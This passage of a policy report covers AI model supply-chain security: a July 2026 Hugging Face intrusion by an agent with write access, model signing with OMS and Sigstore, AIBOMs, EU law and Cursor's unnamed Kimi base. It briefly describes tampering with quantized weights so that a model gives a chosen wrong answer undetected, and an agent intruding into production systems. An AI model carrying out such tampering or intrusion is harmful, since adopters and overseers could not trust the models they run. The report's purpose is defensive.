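Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted apps. The company was more definite about its software packages and container images (ready-made bundles of software), which it said it had "verified clean". Staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the agent had done, and the company brought in outside forensic specialists. The disclosure doesn't mention comparing the hosted model files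 with earlier copies.

A fuller reconstruction followed on 27 July. As Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face found that no unauthorised code change, container image or package had gone out through its software supply chain. But the agent had gained write access to some systems, and Dubach warns that the absence of a shipped change does not prove it lacked that access. OpenAI's account, updated to 29 July, mentions no altered models either.

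So the agent probably didn't alter any hosted models, but outsiders are relying on Hugging Face's reading of its own logs. Adopters can independently check the models they use. According to Dubach, the agent was inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. A company that recorded a file's hash in June could download the file again in August and compare the new hash with the old one. If they matched, the intrusion hadn't changed that file.

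### What a government could advise or supply

The joint guidance already recommends weight-only formats. A government could require them from its own suppliers, with exceptions for models that exist only as pickle files. Most popular new repositories would meet this requirement, and many of the exceptions would be image models such as YOLO. It would be best for publishers to convert the pickle files, because they could do it once per model and post a hash for the new file, so that a thousand adopters wouldn't each have to open the risky one to convert it themselves.

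Advice on pinning models should also cover the library that loads them. A company should pin the model to a fixed version but keep updating the library. A company that had pinned both would still have had the Transformers flaw long after Hugging Face fixed it.

For important systems, Unit 42 recommends an internal mirror, a copy of the model on the company's own storage that staff have scanned and checked. The servers that run the model should load it from there and have no open route to the internet. This would have blocked the Transformers attack even on an old version of the library, because it couldn't have fetched the attacker's code. Small firms may not be able to maintain a mirror. A dated government list of official file hashes, kept outside the hub, would help them too, because anyone could use it to check files for changes after the next break-in.

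Staff should first load an unfamiliar model on an isolated machine with no passwords, customer data or internet connection, and record what it tries to do. Ali and Case's tests took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, excluding the download, and they estimate that one copy of their system could handle about 4,856 models a day. Their Hugging Face sample came to 2,500 uploads a day, so a government agency could afford to run such a service for the public. It would work best for small models, because the test machines had 16 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a model like the 1.56-terabyte Kimi K3. The test could also miss code that waits for a certain date or input.

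Governments could ask hubs to show "not scanned" when no scanner can read a file, and never to give a deleted account's name to someone else. Neither measure would cost much, and the second would stop the takeovers that Unit 42 demonstrated on Hugging Face.

Reporting is the weakest part of the current arrangements. Hugging Face acted within a day when ReversingLabs wrote to it, but copies already downloaded stay in use, and copies on Kaggle and the cloud catalogues, which take models from Hugging Face, may too. National cyber agencies already publish numbered records of software flaws, as INCIBE did for Transformers. They could do the same for malicious model files, taking reports from anyone, passing them to every hub and publishing the hashes. ReversingLabs published hashes for the files it found, and CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a public catalogue of supply chain attacks, records the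 case. A company that keeps the registry of approved models described in the joint guidance could automatically check it against the agencies' list of hashes every night.

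## The OpenSSF standard for signing models

After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company could check a model for changes only if someone had recorded the file's hash beforehand. If the publisher had digitally signed the model, anyone could have checked it, including a company that first downloaded it in August. An intruder who controls the hub but not the publisher's key can't forge the publisher's signature.

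In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for the security of freely shared software, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a common format for such signatures. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer worked on it together.

### From a folder of files to a signature

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes how a publisher signs a model. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the result as a small separate file, which the publisher ships with the model. The model's own files don't change, so the method works with any format.

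Suppose the toy model whose weights file contains only the character 3 also has a configuration file and a conversation template, each a single character long. Its manifest then has three lines.

| File | Contents | SHA-256 begins |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 | 4e074085 |
| Configuration | 1 | 6b86b273 |
| Template | a | ca978112 |

The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives everyone a matching public key to check the signature. RSA, an older signing method, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the hash of the manifest is 4. The publisher raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. An adopter raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If an attacker edits the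 manifest so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches, and the attacker needs the private key to make a new one. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trial, so real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long.

The adopter's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on its own disk and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, recommends doing this straight after the download and again just before loading the model, to catch changes made on the adopter's own storage. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also explains that one signature should cover the whole folder because separately signed files from different versions could get mixed. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), many publishers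 who sign their models sign only the weights, which leaves the templates open to tampering.

A missing signature has to count as a failure. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) points out that an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature file. Software that warns about unsigned models but still loads them gives no protection.

### Whose key it is

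OMS lets a publisher sign a model with its own key, with a certificate or through a login. A signature made with anyone's key can pass verification, so the adopter has to decide whose key to accept.

A company that signs models with its own key pair publishes the public key and must keep the private key secret for as long as it signs models. Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything in the company's name. A certificate is a signed document stating that a key belongs to a named organisation. If a recognised authority issues the certificate, the company can change keys without asking every adopter to fetch the new one, but it must still protect a long-lived private key.

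Sigstore, a free signing service that belongs to OpenSSF, removes the need for a long-lived secret. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and the software creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the public key to that login and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The adopter checks for an account name instead of a key. IBM, for example, tells adopters of its Granite models to expect the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's own login service. Most publishers log in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to the standard's reference software, lists these three providers for individual developers.

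Sigstore also records each signing in a public log that accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. The log combines the hashes of all its entries, pair by pair, into one summary hash. If the operator altered an old entry, the summary would no longer match the copies outsiders had kept. An adopter's software needs only about 30 hashes to confirm that an entry is in a log of a billion, because halving a billion 30 times leaves about one.

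The idea of a public log comes from website security. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates. Engineers then set up public logs of all such certificates so that site owners could spot false ones. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue for the same approach to models because preventing every theft and impersonation is probably impossible. A log at least makes misuse visible. It also assures adopters that they have the same version as everyone else, not one an attacker made for them alone.

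An adopter can't learn from the log or the certificate which identity to look for. The programmer Simon Josefsson complained on a security mailing list that newer signing tools have given up on distributing public keys, which the older system, PGP, at least tried to do (Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*). On Hugging Face's forum, a user who wanted to check signatures outside the website asked where to find publishers' public keys, and the reply was that the site had no such feature (*Location of Public GPG Keys*).

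### What verification catches

If an intruder at the hub changes the 3 in the toy model's weights file to a 2, the file's hash will begin with d4735e3a. The manifest will still list 4e074085, so verification will fail. The intruder could update the manifest with the new hash, but then the signature wouldn't match the manifest. Changing the template from "a" to "b" would also make verification fail, even though the weights are untouched.

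The attacker could also make the same change to a copy, upload it from an account with a name close to the laboratory's, and sign it with that account's identity. Verification would fail if the adopter checked for the laboratory's identity. But if the adopter copied the expected identity from the impostor's page, verification would succeed, because the impostor did sign those files. Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model only for adopters who learned the publisher's identity somewhere other than the hub, although CoSAI says that signing "completely eliminated" this risk.

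If a thief takes over the laboratory's signing account, the thief's signature also passes the check, because it comes from the right identity. With Sigstore, though, the adopter's software requires proof that the signature is in the log, so the thief has to leave an entry there, and a laboratory that monitors the log will find a signing it didn't make. Detection may take hours or days, and companies that download the model in the meantime are exposed. Some laboratories won't monitor the log at all. One of the Sigstore users interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) described monitoring as a burden, and Sigstore was still developing a tool for it in October 2025. A publisher that signs with its own key has no log entries to monitor unless it arranges for its signatures to be logged.

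Kliukovkin notes that an attacker who controls the storage can also replace the current model with an earlier one from the same laboratory, perhaps one with a known fault, or with a different model altogether. Both replacements carry valid signatures, so the adopter has to specify the model and version as well as the signer. A registry of approved hashes already does this.

### What stands behind a signed claim

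CoSAI wants publishers to sign more than hashes. It describes three kinds of claim, each ending with the words "as attested by identity A".

An integrity claim is a statement that a model has a certain hash, which the adopter can fully confirm by hashing the files. A provenance claim is a statement that someone made the model by a certain process from certain inputs, for example by fine-tuning Llama on insurance claims. The adopter can confirm who made the statement but usually has to trust its content, because checking it would mean repeating the work. A property claim is about the model's behaviour, such as a score of 93% on a test. Few people will check such a claim, although anyone with the model and the test can do so by rerunning the test.

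A signature can be valid even when the signed claim is false, but it records who made the claim. CoSAI expects adopters to trust that identity less once they discover the claim was false. This gives companies with reputations to lose, such as NVIDIA or IBM, a strong reason to be truthful, but does little to restrain someone with a new account who can easily open another.

Independent evidence would be better, and the scheme allows for some. Anyone can sign a claim about another party's model, so a testing laboratory could vouch for a score the developer published. Sigstore can also issue identities to automated systems, including Google's cloud platform and GitHub's build service. If such a system signs the record of a training run, an employee can't easily sign a different file under the system's identity, although the adopter must still trust whoever set up the system.

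Most of this is still to come. The October 2025 release of the signing software covers file names and hashes. Its developers describe signed model cards as future work, and CoSAI describes signed provenance the same way.

### Following a model through its changes

A signature stops matching once someone fine-tunes or quantizes the model, so each person who changes it has to sign the new version. If they also sign a statement of what they started from, the statements form a chain. Suppose the consultancy from the earlier example fine-tunes the toy model, which turns the 3 into a 5, and the hobbyist then quantizes it by rounding down to an even number.

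| Signer | Stated step | Input hash begins | Output hash begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Training | None | 4e074085 |
| Consultancy | Fine-tuning | 4e074085 | ef2d127d |
| Hobbyist | Rounding down to an even number | ef2d127d | 4b227777 |

The insurer can follow the hashes from its own copy back to the laboratory. If the hobbyist doesn't sign, the chain breaks and the insurer learns nothing about the earlier steps. The consultancy could also start from a different model and falsely record 4e074085 as its input, because the two hashes don't show that a 3 became a 5. *Atlas* (2025), a design for such chains, suggests adding a fingerprint of the model to the record, which might expose the lie.

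Anyone can check the hobbyist's step by repeating it, but this is hard with real models. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of quantized models in the GGUF format on Hugging Face. Of these, 198 contained usable files. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the 198, but none of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization, and the format has no field for some of that information.

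They then tried to rebuild eight files from four well-documented Qwen repositories. The information on the model pages was enough to reproduce one. They reproduced seven on an ordinary PC with two more details: the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, and a compiler setting that controls rounding when the processor multiplies and adds in one step. An Apple computer and a PC differ on this setting by default, and three of the four quantization types that Liu and Tsai compared came out differently on the two machines. Turning the setting off made all four match across the two machines, with no measurable loss of quality in the model they tested, but in September 2026 that still wasn't the default.

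Some quantizers also use a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes a sample text. Liu and Tsai recalculated a calibration file from the same text and got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Publishers therefore have to release the calibration file itself.

Liu and Tsai show that it is unsafe to accept a rebuilt file that only nearly matches the original. In a model with 1.1 billion quantized weights, an attacker could make about two million small random changes that look like ordinary rounding differences. An attacker who chooses the changes carefully needs far fewer. By slightly changing the numbers for a single word, Liu and Tsai got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks detected the changes.

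Under one proposal, whoever quantizes a model would sign a list of every input, including the compiler setting and the calibration file. Volunteers or companies would repeat the quantization and publish their results in a public log, so adopters would only have to look up the result. This would improve on trusting strangers' copies, though it would not detect a fault in the original weights.

### Who signs in late 2026

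The evidence on adoption comes mostly from companies that sign models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing setups. Red Hat, which sells business software built on open-source code, signs the models it packages, including a version of Granite. It uses its general product key and a tool made for software containers.

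NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* uses a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 as its example. Adopters check the copy against NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature proves that NVIDIA released those files. The signature doesn't show whether the files match what Meta released, so adopters have to trust NVIDIA on that, which is probably reasonable.

Hugging Face matters far more, but its support for signing is weak. Its *Signing commits with GPG* covers only GPG, an older tool with which publishers manage their own keys. Fewer than 2% of the site's models used GPG, according to research from 2023 and 2024 that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. The site's "Verified" badge depends on a public key that the publisher adds to the account, so someone who took over the account could presumably add another key and earn the badge.

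None of these accounts mentions signed releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or OpenAI. Meta's staff helped to develop the standard, but the signed Llama model comes from NVIDIA. An adopter can check a particular model in a minute by looking in its folder for a signature file, often named model.sig. For most of the popular open-weight models, adopters will probably have to compare hashes instead.

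Repositories of ordinary software have already tried both required and optional signing. Maven Central, the main repository of Java packages, requires signatures, so its packages have them. The Python Package Index made signatures optional and dropped support for them in 2023, after finding that few developers signed their packages and that many of the signatures were impossible to verify. Voluntary signing with self-managed keys has now failed at two large sites, which suggests that a hub has to require signatures or produce them automatically.

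Checking signatures is even less common than making them. Many companies use a system called Kubernetes to run software across their servers. A Red Hat add-on for Kubernetes can check a model before it starts, but staff have to set it up for each use. Kliukovkin, a contributor to the popular model-serving program KServe, has proposed building the check into KServe. The proposal was still under review in July 2026.

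### How long verification takes

Kliukovkin also measured how much time hashing adds to the download of a 140-gigabyte model, about the size of one with 70 billion weights. The download took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash faster than the disk could write. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read the whole file again. Kimi K3 is about 11 times as large, so a separate pass would take between three and four hours on the same disk. Faster disks would shorten this considerably. The measurements don't include checking the signature, which doesn't take longer for larger models.

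Checking a downloaded model adds almost no time if the software does it during the download. Checking it again before each loading adds more delay. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a small model by current standards, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Moving the work to the graphics chip that runs the model made the check up to 269 times faster. Hashing parts of a large file at the same time also helps, and the OMS software already supports this. Delay is therefore a weak reason not to verify models, at least for companies that can choose their own tools.

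### What a government could publish, sign or require

Adopters most need to know which identity to expect. A government that publishes a list of official accounts and file hashes could add the key, certificate or login that each publisher signs with. One identity would cover all of a publisher's future models, so it would not need updating for each release as hashes do. The 198 repositories that Liu and Tsai studied came from only 61 publishers, so a small office could maintain a list that covered the most popular quantized models, provided their publishers signed. The office would have to sign and date the list and remove stolen keys within hours. The list would still need hashes, because an old or stolen release can also have a valid signature.

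A government agency could also sign the hashes of models it has tested. The signed statement might record that the model with a given manifest scored 93% on a given test on a given date. An adopter could then confirm that its copy is the one the agency examined, even if the developer signs nothing, as seems true of several of the Chinese laboratories whose models are most popular. This would take little extra work, since the agency already has the files. The statement would not cover quantized or fine-tuned copies, so agencies should test and sign the most popular quantized versions separately.

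Procurement is the natural place for a signing requirement. A government could tell its suppliers to deliver every model with a signature covering the whole folder, verify the signature each time the model is loaded, and refuse to run the model if the check fails. If the developer hasn't signed the model, the supplier would sign its own copy and state where it got the files, much as NVIDIA does with Llama. Imposing this on everyone would be premature, because the reference software was still labeled "alpha" in its October 2025 release and a government would learn a good deal from its own contracts first.

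The main objection to signing rules is that they could shut out small publishers. Independent developers account for a large share of downloads on Hugging Face, but many work unpaid and some prefer to stay anonymous. If buyers accept only signed models from listed identities, a skilled hobbyist may lose users to a large company whose quantized copies are no better.

A model hub can make signing easier by doing it for publishers. In an experiment described in OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025), the model hub Kaggle signed each model automatically during the upload, using the publisher's Kaggle account as the identity. Publishers didn't have to handle keys or learn a new tool, and a pseudonymous account would presumably work as well as a company's. But automatic signing gives weaker protection. Researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face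 accounts in 2023, and a thief who can upload to a hub that signs automatically may get a valid signature too. An intruder inside the hub might also be able to get one, though the log would record it.

Automatic signing removes the burden of signing but doesn't make an unknown publisher trusted. A government could help by opening its list to anyone who proves control of an account and a signing identity, without judging the quality of their models. Buyers should also be able to accept a model from someone who isn't on the list. For example, the insurer's vendor could take the hobbyist's file, test it, and sign it under its own name. The hobbyist wouldn't have to do anything, and the vendor would be answerable for the copy it sells.

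## Bills of materials for AI models

A vendor responsible for a model should be able to tell its customers what went into it. The joint guidance tells companies to require this information in an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of the model, its base model, the datasets, the surrounding software and the licences.

Bills of materials for AI models are based on the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a company with SBOMs can search them for that component instead of asking every vendor. A US agency published the first official minimum contents for SBOMs in 2021. In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) recount how US officials argued in 2023 that AI is software, so SBOMs should include models and their data. Friedman led the government's SBOM work for years, so this account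 comes from an advocate of SBOMs.

Most popular models already have a model card, which is written for people and mainly describes what the model does and how to use it. An AIBOM is meant to be read by programs and mainly describes the model's components and where they came from. For example, a card might call a model "a friendly assistant built on Qwen", while an AIBOM would give the exact Qwen version and the hash of its files. Whenever a warning comes out, a company with 300 models can search their AIBOMs in seconds instead of rereading every card.

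### Formats and minimum contents

The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as SBOM formats and now have fields for models, datasets, lineage and licences.

SPDX groups its fields into nine profiles, including one for AI and one for datasets, but only the Core profile is mandatory. SPDX's *AI* requires anyone who uses the AI profile to state which licence applies to the model. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists the model's type and known limitations as optional. A valid file can therefore contain very little about a model's origin.

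Governments have begun to specify what an AIBOM should contain. Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, and its Italian counterpart led this work for the G7 countries. It started with BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and in May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the resulting "minimum elements". The 50 elements, in seven groups, include a model's name, version, producer, hash, licence and training methods, and a dataset's hash, licence and provenance (who collected the data and how).

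The Working Group gives the base model no element of its own, placing it under "model description" with the model's capabilities and limitations. Another element, the "dependency relationship", can record that one component largely derives from another. An author who writes "based on Qwen" in a paragraph of description has followed the guidance, but a program may not find it. Friedman and Leiserson's own list is better here because it has separate entries for the model's lineage, the organisation that originally made it and the supplier it came from. For a hobbyist's copy of Qwen, the maker is Alibaba and the supplier is the hobbyist.

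Friedman and Leiserson also object that the G7 list can't serve as a minimum, because the Working Group says none of it is mandatory. They find some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for suppliers to fill in consistently. They would start with information suppliers can easily obtain and leave harder entries for later, including a dataset's country of origin, which is difficult to state when the data comes from many countries.

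In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 other agencies replaced the 2021 list of what a bill of materials for ordinary software should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds hashes, licences and the SBOM author's signature. SBOM authors must also say whether they don't know a missing entry or are withholding it. The list applies to AI software but has no entries specific to models. It also lets authors leave out files that aren't code, so a supplier could argue that weights needn't appear.

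### An AIBOM for a customer-service model

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example buys a customer-service model. The vendor downloaded a hobbyist's 4-bit copy of a Qwen model and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on its own past customer chats. The vendor delivers the copy and the adapter together. In plain words, the model's AIBOM might look like this.

| Entry | What the vendor writes | What the insurer can check |
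|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The vendor's name and signature | Can verify |
| Files | Hashes of the adapter, base weights, configuration and template | Can verify by hashing the files |
| Immediate base | The hobbyist's 4-bit copy, exact version | Can verify by downloading that version and comparing hashes |
| Original model | Qwen with 8 billion weights, from Alibaba | Rests on the hobbyist's word, which the vendor repeats |
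| Quantization settings | Tool, version and precision | Rests on the hobbyist's word |
| Calibration file | Unknown; the hobbyist deleted it | Nobody can now fill this in |
| Fine-tuning data | 40,000 customer chats from 2025, with a hash | Rests on the vendor's word |
| Fine-tuning steps | Dates, settings and software | Rests on the vendor's word |
| Original training data | Unknown; Alibaba has not published it | Only Alibaba could fill this in |
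| Licences | Apache 2.0 for the base, a commercial licence for the adapter | Can verify the terms, but not that everyone upstream had the right to grant them |
| Software | The libraries that run the model | Can verify by scanning the installation |

The insurer can check the immediate base only because the vendor delivered its adapter separately. If the vendor had merged the adapter into the base, the insurer would have to trust the vendor for that entry too. The vendor probably doesn't know for certain that the hobbyist started from Qwen, since it took the name from the hobbyist's page. Signing the AIBOM doesn't make that claim more reliable.

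If a dispute arises later, an auditor can use the hash of the fine-tuning data to check that the chats the vendor hands over are the ones it listed, but the hash doesn't show that the vendor trained the model on them.

Under CISA's labels, the vendor would mark both the calibration file and Alibaba's training data "unknown", because it has neither. But the calibration file has been deleted, whereas customers can still press Alibaba for its data. A third label, for information that someone further up the supply chain is withholding, would help distinguish the two cases.

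Even with these gaps, the list is useful. If a warning about the hobbyist's copy comes out a year later, the insurer can find that copy in its AIBOMs. Without them it would know only the name of the vendor's product.

### How complete the records on Hugging Face are

A vendor that builds on someone else's model has to fill in much of its AIBOM from the model's page. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested how much these pages provide by running a free OWASP tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool produced a valid CycloneDX file for every model, but its completeness scores averaged 54 out of 100, and none was above 68.7.

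About 73% of the files listed a licence, 39% named a dataset and 17% described the model's limitations. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text. Several other fields, including intended use, were empty in every file. Many model cards describe intended uses, so the tool probably failed to extract them.

The fields that Erfan and colleagues report don't include the base model, so a file could score well without naming it. Many of the 269 top-scoring models were quantized copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen, which presumably scored well because their uploaders had copied the original publisher's documentation. A high score is therefore weak evidence that uploaders have documented their own changes.

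*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29.6% of the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 had a base-model tag and 7.1% had a tag for training datasets. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parent. Some of these models have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch, and an empty tag doesn't distinguish them from derivatives whose makers left it blank.

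The text of a model's card sometimes names its base model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) searched the cards of 2,055 derivatives with known base models, excluding the tags, for the names of other models. The search found the correct base in 54.3% of cases, where it was nearly always the first model named. If the same rate held for a flawed base model with 1,000 derivatives, a search of the cards would miss about 457 of them. A warning about a flawed base model may therefore apply to a company's model even if the model's card doesn't mention that base.

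Licence records are no better. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found that the licence entry was empty for more than half of 317,133 language models. Only 27% were missing in Erfan and colleagues' sample, probably in part because they left out models with few downloads. Even a stated licence may be incomplete. In the *Permissive-Washing* audit, 95.8% of 4,077 models labelled with common permissive licences lacked the full licence text, which those licences require people to pass on.

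Licence restrictions also tend to disappear between dataset and application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application and found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. Permissive licences lasted from dataset to application in 95.1% of chains that began with one. For licences with stronger conditions, such as sharing changes on the same terms or avoiding commercial use, the figure was below 7% in every category. One popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has a permissive licence and appears in 1,656 applications, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, and three have licences requiring derivatives to keep the same terms.

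Courts haven't settled when a dataset's conditions carry over to a model trained on it, so these results don't show that most applications break the law. The chains also cover only models whose makers declared their datasets, and those makers may be more or less careful than most. But an adopter who copies the licence from a model's page into an AIBOM may be recording a permission that nobody upstream had the right to give.

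Software can fill in some missing entries. Ajibode and colleagues trained a program to predict them from the configuration file and the page's tags, and it identified the type of model correctly 97.7% of the time. Sometimes the configuration file includes the name of the base model, as the file for a chatbot called rockchatbot still includes Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. Anyone can edit that line, so it is evidence of the base model, but not proof. A predicted licence is much less useful, because a guess about what the publisher would have chosen gives nobody permission to use the model. An AIBOM should mark inferred entries as inferred.

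These studies mostly measure whether a record exists. Measuring how often records name the wrong base model is harder, because someone has to examine the models themselves.

### Documentation duties in European law

The G7 list is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with parallel duties in the EU AI Act that will bind companies once they take effect. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is also relevant, though only parts of both laws apply in December 2026.

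The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include most commercial software. As CISA notes, it requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. That duty, like most others in the Act, does not start until 11 December 2027, although the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026). Manufacturers will have to show the SBOM to the authorities on request, but not to customers.

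The Act defines software as computer code, so a manufacturer could argue that a model's weights don't belong in the SBOM. The Act doesn't cover hobbyists who publish models without a commercial purpose, but a company that sells a product containing such a model is responsible for the whole product.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Qwen, and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Since 2 August 2025, developers releasing a new general-purpose model have had to keep technical documentation and give a version of it to companies that build on the model. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from both duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. An exempt developer must still publish a summary of its training data and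 have a copyright policy.

Companies that modify a general-purpose model take on a developer's duties only for their own changes. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, they normally take on these duties only if the changes used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the original took 3 million chip-hours, the threshold would be 1 million, while fine-tuning on 40,000 customer chats might take 100. Almost nobody who publishes a derivative on Hugging Face will reach the threshold, although derivatives have the weakest records.

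For high-risk systems, the required documentation is much closer to an AIBOM. According to Friedman and Leiserson, it includes the software components, training methods, datasets and data sources. The requirement also applies to companies that build high-risk systems on open models. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed it to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

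So neither law is likely to require the vendor in the example to give the insurer an AIBOM today. The insurer will have to ask for one in the contract.

### Whether anyone will use them

Critics of bills of materials expect suppliers to produce them for compliance and customers to file them without reading them. The placeholder descriptions on Hugging Face show how easily this can happen, since a field counts as filled even if its text is meaningless. Trent adds that software inventories are becoming less complete as Europe makes them compulsory, because AI coding tools add code that the inventories don't record.

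Experience with software bills of materials (SBOMs) is mixed. Friedman and Leiserson report that more than 24 commercial and open-source tools signed up for a CISA showcase in 2024, and that one tracker counted 88 SBOM-related standards and regulations by June 2026. These figures show that SBOMs are easier to produce and that more rules call for them, but not how many customers open the SBOMs they receive. Naming components consistently has also proved difficult, and is the subject of several technical papers. Friedman now stresses what companies do with the data. *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) describes an interview in which he discusses why knowing what is inside software is only the beginning.

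SBOMs are useful mainly because public databases list known flaws in named versions of software, so a program can check an SBOM against them and flag any matches. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that an AIBOM isn't sufficient by itself and has to connect to tools such as vulnerability scanners. However, there is much less to compare an AIBOM with. A shared list of malicious files from the national cyber agencies would immediately make AIBOMs more useful, and without one a long AIBOM is likely to go unread.

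An AIBOM can also be useful even if nobody reads it on delivery. If the insurer later finds that the vendor's base model isn't the one listed, the false entry may itself be a breach of contract, and the insurer doesn't have to prove the vendor was careless. This gives the vendor a reason to check the hobbyist's claims before repeating them, or to write "unknown".

A government that wants AIBOMs for open-weight models should start with a short list: the file hashes, the exact model it was directly built from, the original model in that lineage, the supplier, the licence and the fine-tuning data. These would cover most of what an adopter needs, as long as each entry also names the person who vouches for it. The G7's 50 elements are too many for a hobbyist, and several, such as system uptime, matter little here.

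Government contracts are a good place to try this. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that agencies first require suppliers to keep an inventory of their models and data and answer questions about it, much as the payment card industry already does for software. Their model legislation then allows 540 days to agree on the contents of an AIBOM and another 180 to write it into procurement rules. About two years is slow given how quickly companies are adopting these models, but suppliers could start on the inventory immediately.

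Hubs such as Hugging Face could require each uploader to say whether a model is trained from scratch, derived from a named version of another model, or of unknown origin. Answering would take a few seconds and would end the ambiguity of an empty tag, though uploaders could still lie.

A government could also test its suppliers' AIBOMs fairly cheaply. It could send each supplier a practice warning about a particular base model and measure how long the supplier takes to say whether it uses that model or a derivative of it. A supplier with a working inventory should be able to answer the same day.

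## Cursor's use of Kimi, and tests that identify a model's ancestor

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2. Cursor's announcement, *Introducing Composer 2*, credits the model's quality to the company's "first continued pretraining run", meaning further training of an existing model on a large body of text, in this case mostly code. The announcement doesn't name the existing model, which was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

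An AIBOM doesn't help a customer if the vendor leaves out the base model or names the wrong one. A lineage test might help in that case, because it uses a model's weights or its answers to estimate whether the model derives from another.

### How the base model came out

VentureBeat reported that a developer who goes by Fynn discovered Cursor's use of Kimi within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's internet traffic through a program that displayed it and saw a request for a model labelled "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part of the label refers to Kimi K2.5, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2.

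The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees who had examined the model. A personal blog post, *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026), adds that Moonshot's head of pretraining posted about how similar the two models' tokenizers were and later deleted the posts.

Both companies confirmed the link by 20 March. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. According to Dataconomy, Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote that about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to name the base model "a miss" and promised to name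 the base of the next model.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, as the base model. It says the company chose Kimi after testing how well candidates knew code and how efficiently they would run. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* also names Kimi K2.5. In May, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* identified Kimi K2.5 as the base in a single sentence.

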